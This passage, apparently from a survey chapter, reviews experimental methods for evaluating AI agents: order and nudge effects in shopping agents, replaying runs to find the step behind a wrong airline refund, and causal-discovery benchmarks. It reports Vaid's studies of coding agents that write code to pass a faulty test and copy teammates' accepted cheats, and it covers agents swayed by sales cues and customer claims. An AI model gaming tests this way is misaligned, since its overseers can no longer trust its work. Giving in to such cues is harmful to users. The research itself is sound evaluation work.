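An order effect does not always harm the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no order effect in the original trials, but favoured the second product by 47 points when ratings and prices were equal. It seems to have used order mainly to break ties, which matters little to the user but a great deal to the seller of the other product. Order outweighed ratings and prices in GPT-4.1 Nano's choices, so its users would often get the worse product.

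Nudges are harder to judge because some of them contain useful information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item, and a ban on returns is a real drawback. A Wirecutter recommendation, if true, is evidence of quality, but a one-hour deadline is not. The average nudge effect therefore combines sensible and gullible responses, and evaluators should not treat it as an error rate.

Whether a choice is an error also depends on what the user wants. Cherep and colleagues gave six models a one-line description of the user. When agents were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudge effect nearly vanished. When they were told that the user valued those recommendations highly, they chose the nudged product almost every time and largely stopped responding to price and ratings. Descriptions of the user's preferences about price and ratings had similar effects.

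An airline would want its agent to respond to a passenger's tight budget, but always choosing the cheapest flight could serve that passenger badly. They might still pay $5 more to avoid a night in an airport. The agents in ABxLab are hard to fault, because their instructions named a priority without saying how much it was worth. A fairer test would state the trade-off. For example, if a passenger will pay up to $50 to arrive three hours earlier, the evaluator can vary the price difference and see whether the agent switches flights at about $50.

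### Randomising a whole page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used a mock shop called ACES that displays several products on one page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags such as "Sponsored". Their estimate of the effect of ratings therefore comes from an experiment, whereas ABxLab relied on rating differences already in the catalogue.

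With more than two products, they used a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a score Uⱼ, the sum of the weights for its position, tags, price and other features, and the probability that the agent chooses it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where the sum runs over all the products on the page. Adding a feature with weight β multiplies a product's odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a weight of 1.06. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The tag raises these to 0.111 × e^1.06 = 0.321, which is a probability of 24.3%. These are the results of three changes to such a product:

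| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The weights can also express a feature's value in money. Claude Sonnet 4's weight was −1.623 on the logarithm of price and 1.06 on the "Overall Pick" tag, so a seller who gained the tag could multiply the price by e^(1.06/1.623) = 1.92 and keep the same share of sales.

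A product's position on the page had a large effect on whether agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Telling agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. Position still mattered when agents received a plain text list with no page layout.

Allouah and colleagues had no human participants, but they note that the agents' price sensitivity was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

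### Results from newer models

Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. In a later poster on ACES, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues present results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The agents were still less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose the platform's own picks, and the effect of a product's position still differed between models.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) also reports order effects in experiments where agents chose between software tools. When both descriptions were neutral, GPT-5.4-mini favoured the tool in the first slot by 94 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the one in the second slot by 59.

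In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether more reasoning protects agents from nudges. They adapted an experiment on human shoppers, running 3,600 agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated grocery store. Each agent had either no reasoning or high reasoning, and saw a neutral store, one with default choices, or one with messages about social influence. It then chose one product in each of six categories.

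Both nudges worked, but high reasoning weakened the effect of defaults and strengthened the effect of social influence. The factorial design revealed these opposite changes, which averaging over the two nudges could have hidden. In exploratory analysis, the weaker response to defaults occurred mainly in the larger models and the stronger response to social influence mainly in the smaller ones. A company therefore can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will make its agent harder to steer.

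### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

Random assignment can also test whether agents influence one another. In one of 17 preregistered experiments by Vaid, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, as an earlier section mentioned. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to abort and explain if they could not complete the task.

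Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if not. In the experiment that produced the 94% figure, the cheats came from live teammates, so which agents saw a cheat wasn't random. Only 4% of agents cheated when their record contained nothing but honest work, but the agents who saw a cheat may have been working on problems where cheating was easier.

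Vaid's later experiments removed this difficulty by planting a record and changing one feature at a time. Most had 84 agents per condition, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. These are some of the results, for gpt-5.6-luna unless the table names another model:

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| The same, for gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
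| The same, for gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest teammate's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| An accepted cheat on the previous problem, in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a fresh agent receives only the first agent's notes | 32% | 39% |

Across ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). The size of the effect depends on the control group. gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone, compared with 44% in the table's first row. Vaid attributes the higher rates in teams without a cheat to a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty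 record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. These groups differ in both the sentence and the team setting, but the sentence is the likelier cause because 4 in 68 is close to the rate for agents working alone.

A teammate's cheat might spread because it looks permitted, or because it supplies working code. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents identical code with different labels. The odds of copying were 22 times as high when the record labelled the cheat as accepted as when it labelled it as rejected or reversed, or gave no label, so apparent permission matters. But rejection did not stop the copying. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. No group had a record that left out the rejected cheats, so the experiment can't establish how much cheating would remain if the team never saw them.

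Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude models do not always resist, however. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Researchers who preregister a study choose the whole plan in advance, including the measures. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the sample size, the main outcome, the analysis code and a predicted range for the result. Vaid will release these plans with the published article, and readers will then be able to check them. The pooled figure of 119 is weaker evidence in this respect, because Vaid planned that analysis only after the experiments.

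### Limits of random assignment

Large numbers of trials can make these experiments look more general than they are. Vaid's total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in every round it plays. There are about 12,400 distinct agents, and most of the total comes from a single model. In the largest experiment, each of 12 networks of 256 agents included one planted cheater. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds on one programming problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. Two problems are too few to show how far cheating spreads in general.

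The choice of products causes the same difficulty. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. They raised the price of a product with a sales message until the agent chose it only half the time. For one message about sales figures, GPT-4o reached that point at a premium of 12.9% overall, but at anywhere from 10% to more than 26% depending on the pair. Results can also change when the materials stay the same. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that a GPT-3.5 model, judging the same film summaries twice on one day, chose the first option in 11% of cases and then in 49%.

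A forced choice between two products limits what an evaluator can learn. Real shoppers can compare many products, ask a question or buy nothing. Cherep and colleagues repeated their experiment with three products and six models, and found even larger effects of ratings, between 74 and 98 points. Forced choices also can't show which messages are stronger when the agent almost always chooses the product that has one. Buecheler and colleagues tested six messages that each led GPT-4o to choose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, and found that they were worth price premiums from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choice rates and premiums can also rank messages differently. The agent chose a product 95% of the time when told that few items were left, but that claim was worth a premium of only 1.6%. Telling the agent that 9 out of 10 buyers keep one product, and that 1 in 10 returns the other,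 led it to choose the first product only 72% of the time but was worth a premium of 22.3%.

Small changes in wording can matter too. When Buecheler and colleagues rewrote one product description in twelve truthful ways, the premium ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. An experiment with two sentences about authority therefore measures the effect of those sentences and gives little evidence about authority in general. Using many sentences of each type would give a better estimate of the general effect.

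Finally, the results apply only to the model versions tested. Allouah and colleagues found that an update can drastically change which products an agent buys, even when the shop stays the same. The airline should therefore keep its trials and rerun them on each new version from its provider before that version starts choosing flights for passengers.

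## Replaying a run to find the step that caused the outcome

Randomised trials show an agent's tendencies over many runs. When one customer receives a refund she should not have had, the airline's engineers also want to know what went wrong in that particular run. Counting only the agent's own actions, the failed $240 refund might look like this:

1. The agent asks for the booking reference.
2. It looks up the booking.
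3. It refuses the refund.
4. The customer claims that the airline cancelled the flight, and the agent writes in its reasoning that she now qualifies.
5. It calls the refund tool.
6. It confirms the refund.

Action 5 moved the money, but the agent had already made the decision at action 4. Engineers who blame action 5 may look for a fault in the refund tool.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

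The easiest way to find the decisive step is to ask a model judge to identify it from the transcript. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well this works on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, an annotation marks the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to Shah, the best judge in the original tests identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

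The highest accuracy so far on all 184 runs appears to be 52.7%, reported in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Their system maps which steps use information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces how each mistake spread, and asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed.

Newer models alone don't explain the improvement. Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, the model behind their best result, the three prompts from the original benchmark. It found the right step in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole transcript at once, 27.2% when it went step by step, and 31.5% when it repeatedly halved the transcript. Even when it read the whole transcript at once, its answer was within three steps of the error in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. Simple prompting therefore usually finds the right part of the run, and DeFA is mainly better at picking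 the exact step.

Another approach uses a model's activations as it reads the transcript. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on these activations from 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. The network identified the correct step in 45.4% of Who&When's runs by automatically generated teams and 33.3% of those by hand-built teams.

A judge can score well on some benchmarks without understanding the failure. On Who&When's hand-built teams, always naming the last step is right 12.1% of the time, not far below the 17.2% that a GPT-4o judge achieved in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). On some benchmarks, always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time, according to the same work as cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, consists of runs with deliberately inserted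 errors. In one part of it, the agents write no further reasoning after making the inserted error, so a judge could locate 99.7% of these errors just by naming the last step that contains any reasoning, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026).

Missing information also makes it harder than necessary to find the step that caused the outcome. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that earlier benchmarks recorded what the agents wrote but not the inputs they saw.

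Statistical methods can also work from finished logs, without reruns. Shah mentions a 2025 method by Ma and colleagues that uses causal discovery, which infers a graph of causes from patterns of dependence in recorded data. It can go wrong if the logs leave out a common cause. For example, if they don't record how difficult each request was, the graph could wrongly show that re-reading the refund policy lowers accuracy.

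Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that reading a finished transcript can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They had two language models classify 41 papers that analyse agents' failures. One model found a single paper that restored a run partway through and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

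### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, does continue the run. To test action k, it works as follows:

1. It restores the state just before action k and keeps all earlier actions as they were.
2. The same model chooses action k again, or the tester replaces it.
3. The agent continues to the end and chooses every later action anew.
4. The software repeats this many times and calculates the share of runs that end badly.
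5. It compares this share with the original outcome and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

A tester can make five kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the agent chooses again | The agent responds afresh to the claim about the cancellation |
| Action | The action at step k | The agent looks up the flight instead of issuing the refund |
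| Observation | The result that comes back | The booking tool reports that the flight is cancelled |
| Context | The message history | The customer never mentions a promise |
| Policy | The model, from step k onward | A newer model takes over the conversation |

Resampling measures how much the outcome depended on the agent's choice at that point. The other interventions test particular explanations. For example, if the agent rarely issues the refund once the tester deletes the claim about the cancellation, that claim probably influenced the original run.

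Editing the message history does not change the environment. If a tester deletes a mistaken refund from the messages but leaves it in the database, the agent faces a situation that could not arise in a real conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend either restarting from a point before the event or changing the history and the environment together.

### Why an early step can look responsible

Suppose the agent accepts this customer's claim 30% of the time, and almost always pays once it has accepted. Resampling each action would then give these results:

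| Action resampled | Runs ending in a wrong refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for the booking reference | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Look up the booking | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Refuse | 30% | −70 points |
| 4. Accept the claim | 30% | −70 points |
| 5. Call the refund tool | 98% | −2 points |
| 6. Confirm the refund | 100% | 0 |

How the agent asks for the booking reference makes no difference to the outcome. Resampling that request (action 1) rescues most runs only because the agent later receives the customer's claim again and makes a new decision about whether to accept it. This makes the request appear to matter as much as accepting the claim.

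Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because after it the agent can no longer make the run succeed by deciding again. With 20 reruns per action, all 20 reruns from action 5 will probably end in a refund, so the rule correctly picks action 4.

The action that the rule picks can change with the number of reruns. With 1,000 reruns from action 5, about 980 would end in a refund. That is enough to show that the 2-point effect is real, so the rule would now pick action 5. A tester can avoid this by also requiring a minimum effect, such as 10 points.

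A failure can also begin before the last step at which it could be avoided. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would prevent the failure, and so would correcting the amount at step 40. Engineers who want to prevent similar failures will probably care more about step 5.

### When two steps cause a failure together

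Suppose a wrong refund goes through only if the agent misreads the booking and then also misses the mistake when it checks its work. Each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent redoes it. The probability of failure depends on which of the two original mistakes the tester keeps:

| Mistakes kept | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the misreading | 0.30 |
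| Only the missed check | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Testing one step at a time overstates the steps' combined effect. Resampling the reading also resamples the later check, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the check lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redoing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would attribute the failure to the check alone, not to the misreading.

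Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total fairly. The tester starts with neither mistake in place, adds them one at a time, and notes how much each raises the probability of failure. The Shapley value of a step is its average contribution over all possible orders:

| Order | Misreading adds | Missed check adds |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading first | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
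| Missed check first | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The two steps contribute equally to the failure, and their values add up to 0.91. Shah simulated a failure with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one, with a total of 0.909.

Ten steps have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so Shah's software samples orders at random. The method is also harder to apply to real agents, because the tester has to keep a later action fixed while the agent redoes an earlier one. If the agent now reads the booking correctly and decides to refuse the refund, forcing it to approve the refund anyway creates a run that the agent would hardly ever produce. This problem does not arise in Shah's simulation, where the steps go wrong independently.

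### CausalFlow and the search for a repair

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a different question. For each step i of a failed run, a language model proposes K small corrections, and the system tests whether the run would then succeed. The step's responsibility score is

CRS(i) = max over k = 1, …, K of 1[the run succeeds with correction k].

The bracket equals 1 if the run succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a step counts as responsible if a single correction there makes the run succeed. A step can meet this test even if the agent did nothing wrong there. For example, the refund agent was right to refuse at action 3, but the run would have succeeded if it had also passed the customer to a human colleague.

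The test also becomes easier to satisfy as K grows. If each correction works with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a step counts as responsible is

1 − (1 − r)ᴷ.

With r = 0.1, this probability is 10% for one correction, 27% for three, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. An irrelevant step can pass after even fewer corrections if the agent makes its later decisions again in each rerun. In the refund example, reruns from action 1 succeed 70% of the time, so if we tried three slightly reworded requests for the booking reference, at least one rerun would succeed in 97% of cases (1 − 0.3³).

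Bonagiri and colleagues used K = 3 on four sets of problems and found repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

| Problems | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 52.4% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 41.2% |
| SealQA Hard (web research) | 146 | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 335 | 44.5% |

Two features of the experiment make these results hard to interpret. First, the model that proposed the corrections could see the right answer, although it was told not to use it directly. In a smaller test on SealQA Hard, hiding the answer lowered the share of corrections that worked from 63% to 41%. Second, the system ran the corrected version only for the Python programs. For the other problems, a language model predicted the outcome. The researchers checked some of the web research corrections by hand and, excluding unclear cases,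 confirmed 20 of 22 on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp.

The researchers also report that 68–84% of the steps their method flagged were correct. But they counted a flagged step as correct if a repair at that step worked, so this figure can't show that the step caused the failure.

Finding repairs is still useful, since an airline may care more about fixing its agent than about assigning blame. But asking an agent to revise its whole answer sometimes works better. Self-Refine, which does this, repaired 80.3% of failures on the Python programs, though with larger changes.

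*AgenTracer* uses replay only during training. The researchers changed actions in failed runs and replayed the runs to find the decisive errors. They also created failures by inserting faults, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. The trained model predicts the decisive step from a transcript, without replay. Jin and colleagues list its accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% for automatically generated teams and 20.7% for hand-built ones, both below ReCast's.

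### Comparing a repair with doing nothing

An agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything, so ReplayRCA compares each correction with a placebo. A model reads a failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The software restores the environment, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

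Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The runs averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the placebo test, the software chose a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a model that changed nothing would receive credit for these successes. The rate could be even higher for ordinary failures, because the researchers had selected runs that rarely succeeded when restarted from the first irreversible action.

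In one run, the agent paid compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five without the correction. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts instead of none. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the original refund. Five attempts give only a rough estimate for a single run, but they are enough to show when a convincing explanation has led to a bad repair.

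Whether a repair works also depends on which model finishes the run. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) selected repairs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the simulated household ALFWorld by letting either that model or the larger Qwen2.5-14B finish the runs. Repairs selected with the larger model raised the small model's chance of success by 25 percentage points less than repairs selected with the small model itself. Repairs selected with a version of the small model that had one further round of training did worse still, losing 55–60 points when used on its predecessor. The airline should therefore replay a failure with the same model version that failed, not with a stronger or newer one.

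Liao and Liang also tested simple rules for accepting a repair, including one like CausalFlow's that requires only one successful replay. In runs selected because some repair was known to help, these rules scored 23–58 points lower than ranking the repairs by how often they worked. The rules did worse because they did not distinguish a repair that works once from one that works nearly every time.

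### Imperfect replays

All these methods assume that the software can return a run to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state from a snapshot and compared what happened next with what had happened in the original run. The results differed for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

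The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. The restored copies all started from the same wrong position and so agreed with one another in every state. A tester who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was perfect. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all the differences from the original run disappeared.

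These differences never changed the final grade, but the test did not use a language model, so their effect on real agents is unknown. Causal Agent Replay compares distributions of outcomes, so each rerun needs to have the same probabilities as the original but does not need to match it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure and publish the agreement between reruns and the original, which Shah's paper does not do.

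Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked for the same problem in 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the agents' recorded code and counted a run as matching only if the printed output, database changes and test results were all the same as in the original. Under the benchmark's stated settings, 42 runs matched, and 68 matched when they reset the random number generator before every interaction.

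Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 runs, the first difference was in the expiry details of a login token, and 24 of these still ended with the same database and test results. But a live agent reads such text and might respond differently. Reconstructions can also differ even when their results match. In one case, two reconstructions passed all the checks, yet the same further commands added a playlist in one and failed with an authorisation error in the other. Logging out had cancelled the login token those commands needed, but only in the reconstruction where they failed.

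Real tools are harder to restore than simulated ones. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) regard counterfactual replay as stronger evidence than other ways of attributing an outcome to a step, but note that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit its precision. The airline would have to use simulated tools to replay any steps it can't reverse, and the result would hold for the real system only if those tools behaved like the real ones.

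### Cost, noisy graders and artificial tests

Replaying a long run takes many actions because each rerun continues to the end. Testing every step of a 66-step run with 20 reruns each would take about 44,000 actions. If the chance of rescue only falls as the run goes on, a tester can find the point of commitment by repeatedly halving the range, which requires testing about seven steps instead of 66. Computing Shapley values takes many more actions, since each order requires its own reruns. CausalFlow's experiments cost only about $130 in total, but they mostly involved short tasks and predicted outcomes.

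Grading errors can make the wrong step look like the cause. Suppose a model judge wrongly passes 5% of failed runs. Resampling the refund agent's final message would then appear to rescue 5% of runs, even though the money had already been sent. With 200 reruns, this effect would be statistically significant, and the point-of-commitment rule would wrongly select the message. Shah prefers graders that apply fixed rules. For the refund agent, comparing the final database with the correct one would avoid the problem.

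Shah has validated Causal Agent Replay only on two small artificial models. In the first, the middle of three steps determined the outcome. The second was the two-step failure described above. The method gave the right answer in both, which shows that the calculations work when the causes are simple and known. Real runs are longer, and each action depends on what came before.

Runs with deliberately inserted errors would be a stricter test, because the testers would know where the mistake was. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. DeFA located 80.3% of the inserted errors in a sample from Who&When Pro, compared with 52.7% of the errors in Who&When.

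## Testing whether agents can discover causes by experiment

In the studies so far, the evaluator runs the experiments. Companies also want agents that can run experiments themselves, for example to find out why a process has started to fail. Such an agent can give the right answer while working from a wrong theory, so evaluators have to check both the answer and the theory.

Suppose the airline asks a second agent to find out what drives the refund agent's mistakes. It looks at three variables:

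- X is the number of flights cancelled that day.
- Z is the number of refund requests, in hundreds.
- Y is the number of wrong refunds.

Cancellations actually cause requests, which in turn cause wrong refunds, with Z = 3X and Y = 2Z. The second agent's theory is that cancellations cause both directly, with Z = 3X and Y = 6X. On a day with four cancellations, there are 1,200 requests and 24 wrong refunds, as the theory predicts. The theory remains accurate until someone sets Z by hand. If the airline diverts most requests to human staff, so that only 500 reach the refund agent, wrong refunds fall to 10, but the theory still predicts 24.

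An evaluator who knows the true graph can find the mistake without waiting for this to happen. The true arrows are X→Z and Z→Y, and the agent's are X→Z and X→Y. Half of the agent's arrows are correct, so its precision is 0.5. It found half of the true arrows, so its recall is also 0.5. Their combination is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5.

Structural Hamming distance counts the arrows that are missing, extra or reversed. Here Z→Y is missing and X→Y is extra, so the distance is 2. A reversed arrow usually adds 1 to this distance but counts as two errors in F1, a wrong arrow and a missed true one. Neither metric measures whether the numbers in the equations are correct.

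### CausaLab

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, score both the agent's answer and its theory. Each episode takes place in a simulated laboratory with two crystals. Properties such as temperature and conductivity affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. The software draws a new structural causal model at random for each episode, so the agent can't remember the answer from its training. An episode goes like this:

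1. The agent reads records of earlier measurements.
2. It changes one property of the first crystal and sees the new values of every property and of the frequency. It can repeat this until it runs out of interventions.
3. At every step, it writes down its current hypothesis in a fixed format: the arrows, the equation for the frequency and the coefficients. A program turns this into a graph and compares it with the true one.
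4. When it is ready, the agent moves on to the second crystal, which obeys the same equations. It sees all the properties except the frequency, which it has to predict. It can't go back to the first crystal.

In the standard version with k variables, the agent gets two earlier records and 4(k − 1) interventions, or 20 interventions for six variables.

An intervention here is weaker than do() because it replaces only the constant in a property's equation and leaves the influence of other properties in place. If the refund example worked this way, setting Z to 5 on a day with four cancellations would give Z = 5 + 3 × 4 = 17.

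These are the results for GPT-5.2-high (GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort) on systems with six variables, with 50 episodes per row:

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1, all arrows | F1, arrows into frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 5 records and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

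In the first row, the agent found all the direct causes of the frequency, and every arrow it drew was correct. It left out most of the arrows between other properties, which it didn't need because the second crystal displays those properties. Yang and colleagues present this result as a gap between predicting and understanding, but the agent's graph was incomplete rather than wrong, unlike the theory in the refund example.

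Being able to intervene greatly improved the graph, and did so again with four variables and with a weaker model, GPT-5-mini. Interventions may also have made predictions worse, but the evidence is weaker, because the fall from 92% to 80% is six episodes, or about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two sets of episodes as independent.

The strangest result is in the row with interventions alone. With four variables and three interventions, GPT-5.2-high predicted every frequency correctly, but its F1 for the arrows into the frequency was only 0.32. Predicting a new crystal's frequency with the wrong equation is hard, so the agent probably used a better theory than the one it wrote down. The graph score therefore partly measures how accurately the agent records its theory.

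Changing the equations gives clearer evidence of a gap in understanding. Replacing linear equations with quadratic ones in the same four-variable graphs reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 48% to 24%. The precision of its arrows did not fall, but its F1 for the coefficients in the frequency equation dropped from 0.59 to 0.25. It could still find plausible causes but was much worse at working out how much each one mattered.

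### Supplied experiments and premature stopping

To separate choosing experiments from interpreting them, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions and did not let it run its own:

| Variables | Experiments | Correct predictions | F1, all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agent's own | 48% | 0.79 |
| 4 | Supplied | 90% | 0.73 |
| 6 | Agent's own | 24% | 0.63 |
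| 6 | Supplied | 44% | 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that supplied results can't replace an agent's own choice of experiments, because the graphs became slightly worse. However, the drops in F1 are small and have no confidence intervals, while the 42-percentage-point gain in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The agent's own experiments were evidently much less useful for predicting the frequency than the supplied results.

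Agents also stopped early. GPT-5-mini left about half of its interventions unused. Stopping early can't alone explain its failures, since it left about as many unused when it succeeded, and larger budgets brought only modest gains. The final hypothesis mostly fitted the data in successful runs, but in failed runs it contradicted measurements that the agent had already collected.

Yang and colleagues therefore added one step, in which the agent checks its hypothesis against all its data before committing to an answer. Accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%, or from 24 episodes to 30. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

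√(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.60 × 0.40/50) ≈ 0.099,

so the gain is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. A paired comparison of the same 50 systems could be more convincing. If the check rescued six episodes and spoiled none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it rescued 12 and spoiled six, the figure would be 24%. The check is cheap and sensible, but its benefit needs a larger test.

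### What observation alone can identify

In CausaLab, GPT-5.2-high needed interventions to recover most of the graph. Some of the limit on learning from observation is mathematical and applies to any method. Suppose the variables in the refund example also have some random noise. In the true chain, X→Z→Y, cancellations and wrong refunds are correlated, but cancellations don't help predict wrong refunds once we know the number of requests. The same is true of X←Z→Y and X←Z←Y, so no amount of observation can distinguish these three graphs without further assumptions. Observation could rule out the second agent's theory, Z←X→Y, which implies that requests don't help predict wrong refunds once we know the number of cancellations.

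An intervention on Z settles the matter. If wrong refunds change and cancellations don't, the arrows must be X→Z and Z→Y.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests whether agents can both choose experiments and infer causes from the results. Agents receive a small table of data, can intervene by setting one variable at a time to a fixed value, and then submit a causal graph. They can leave a link without a direction if they are unsure. The benchmark has 48 systems of four to seven variables, with linear equations, normally distributed noise and no hidden causes. Agents are allowed the minimum number of interventions needed to settle every direction, plus up to two extra.

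The main comparison is with the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method from the 1990s:

1. It starts with a link between every pair of variables.
2. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or once it accounts for some of the others.
3. If two unlinked variables are both linked to a third, and accounting for the third was not what made them independent, it points both arrows at the third.
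4. It adds any other directions that follow logically, for example because the graph must not contain a loop.

PC leaves the remaining links without a direction, so Deb and colleagues added a simple greedy rule to orient them. The program picks the variable with the most undirected links, sets it to 3 above its average, and draws an arrow to each neighbour on those links whose average then shifts by more than 0.5.

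The benchmark scores a submission in three layers. The first compares its links, and the directions that can be determined from observation alone, with what a perfect observer could know. The second compares all its arrows with the true graph, using F1 and structural Hamming distance. The third measures how efficiently the agent used interventions.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hamming distance | Efficiency |
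|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with the greedy rule | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with statistical tools | 46.0% | 22.7% | 28.0% | 8.06 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with statistical tools | 48.0% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 6.58 | 100% |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 | – |

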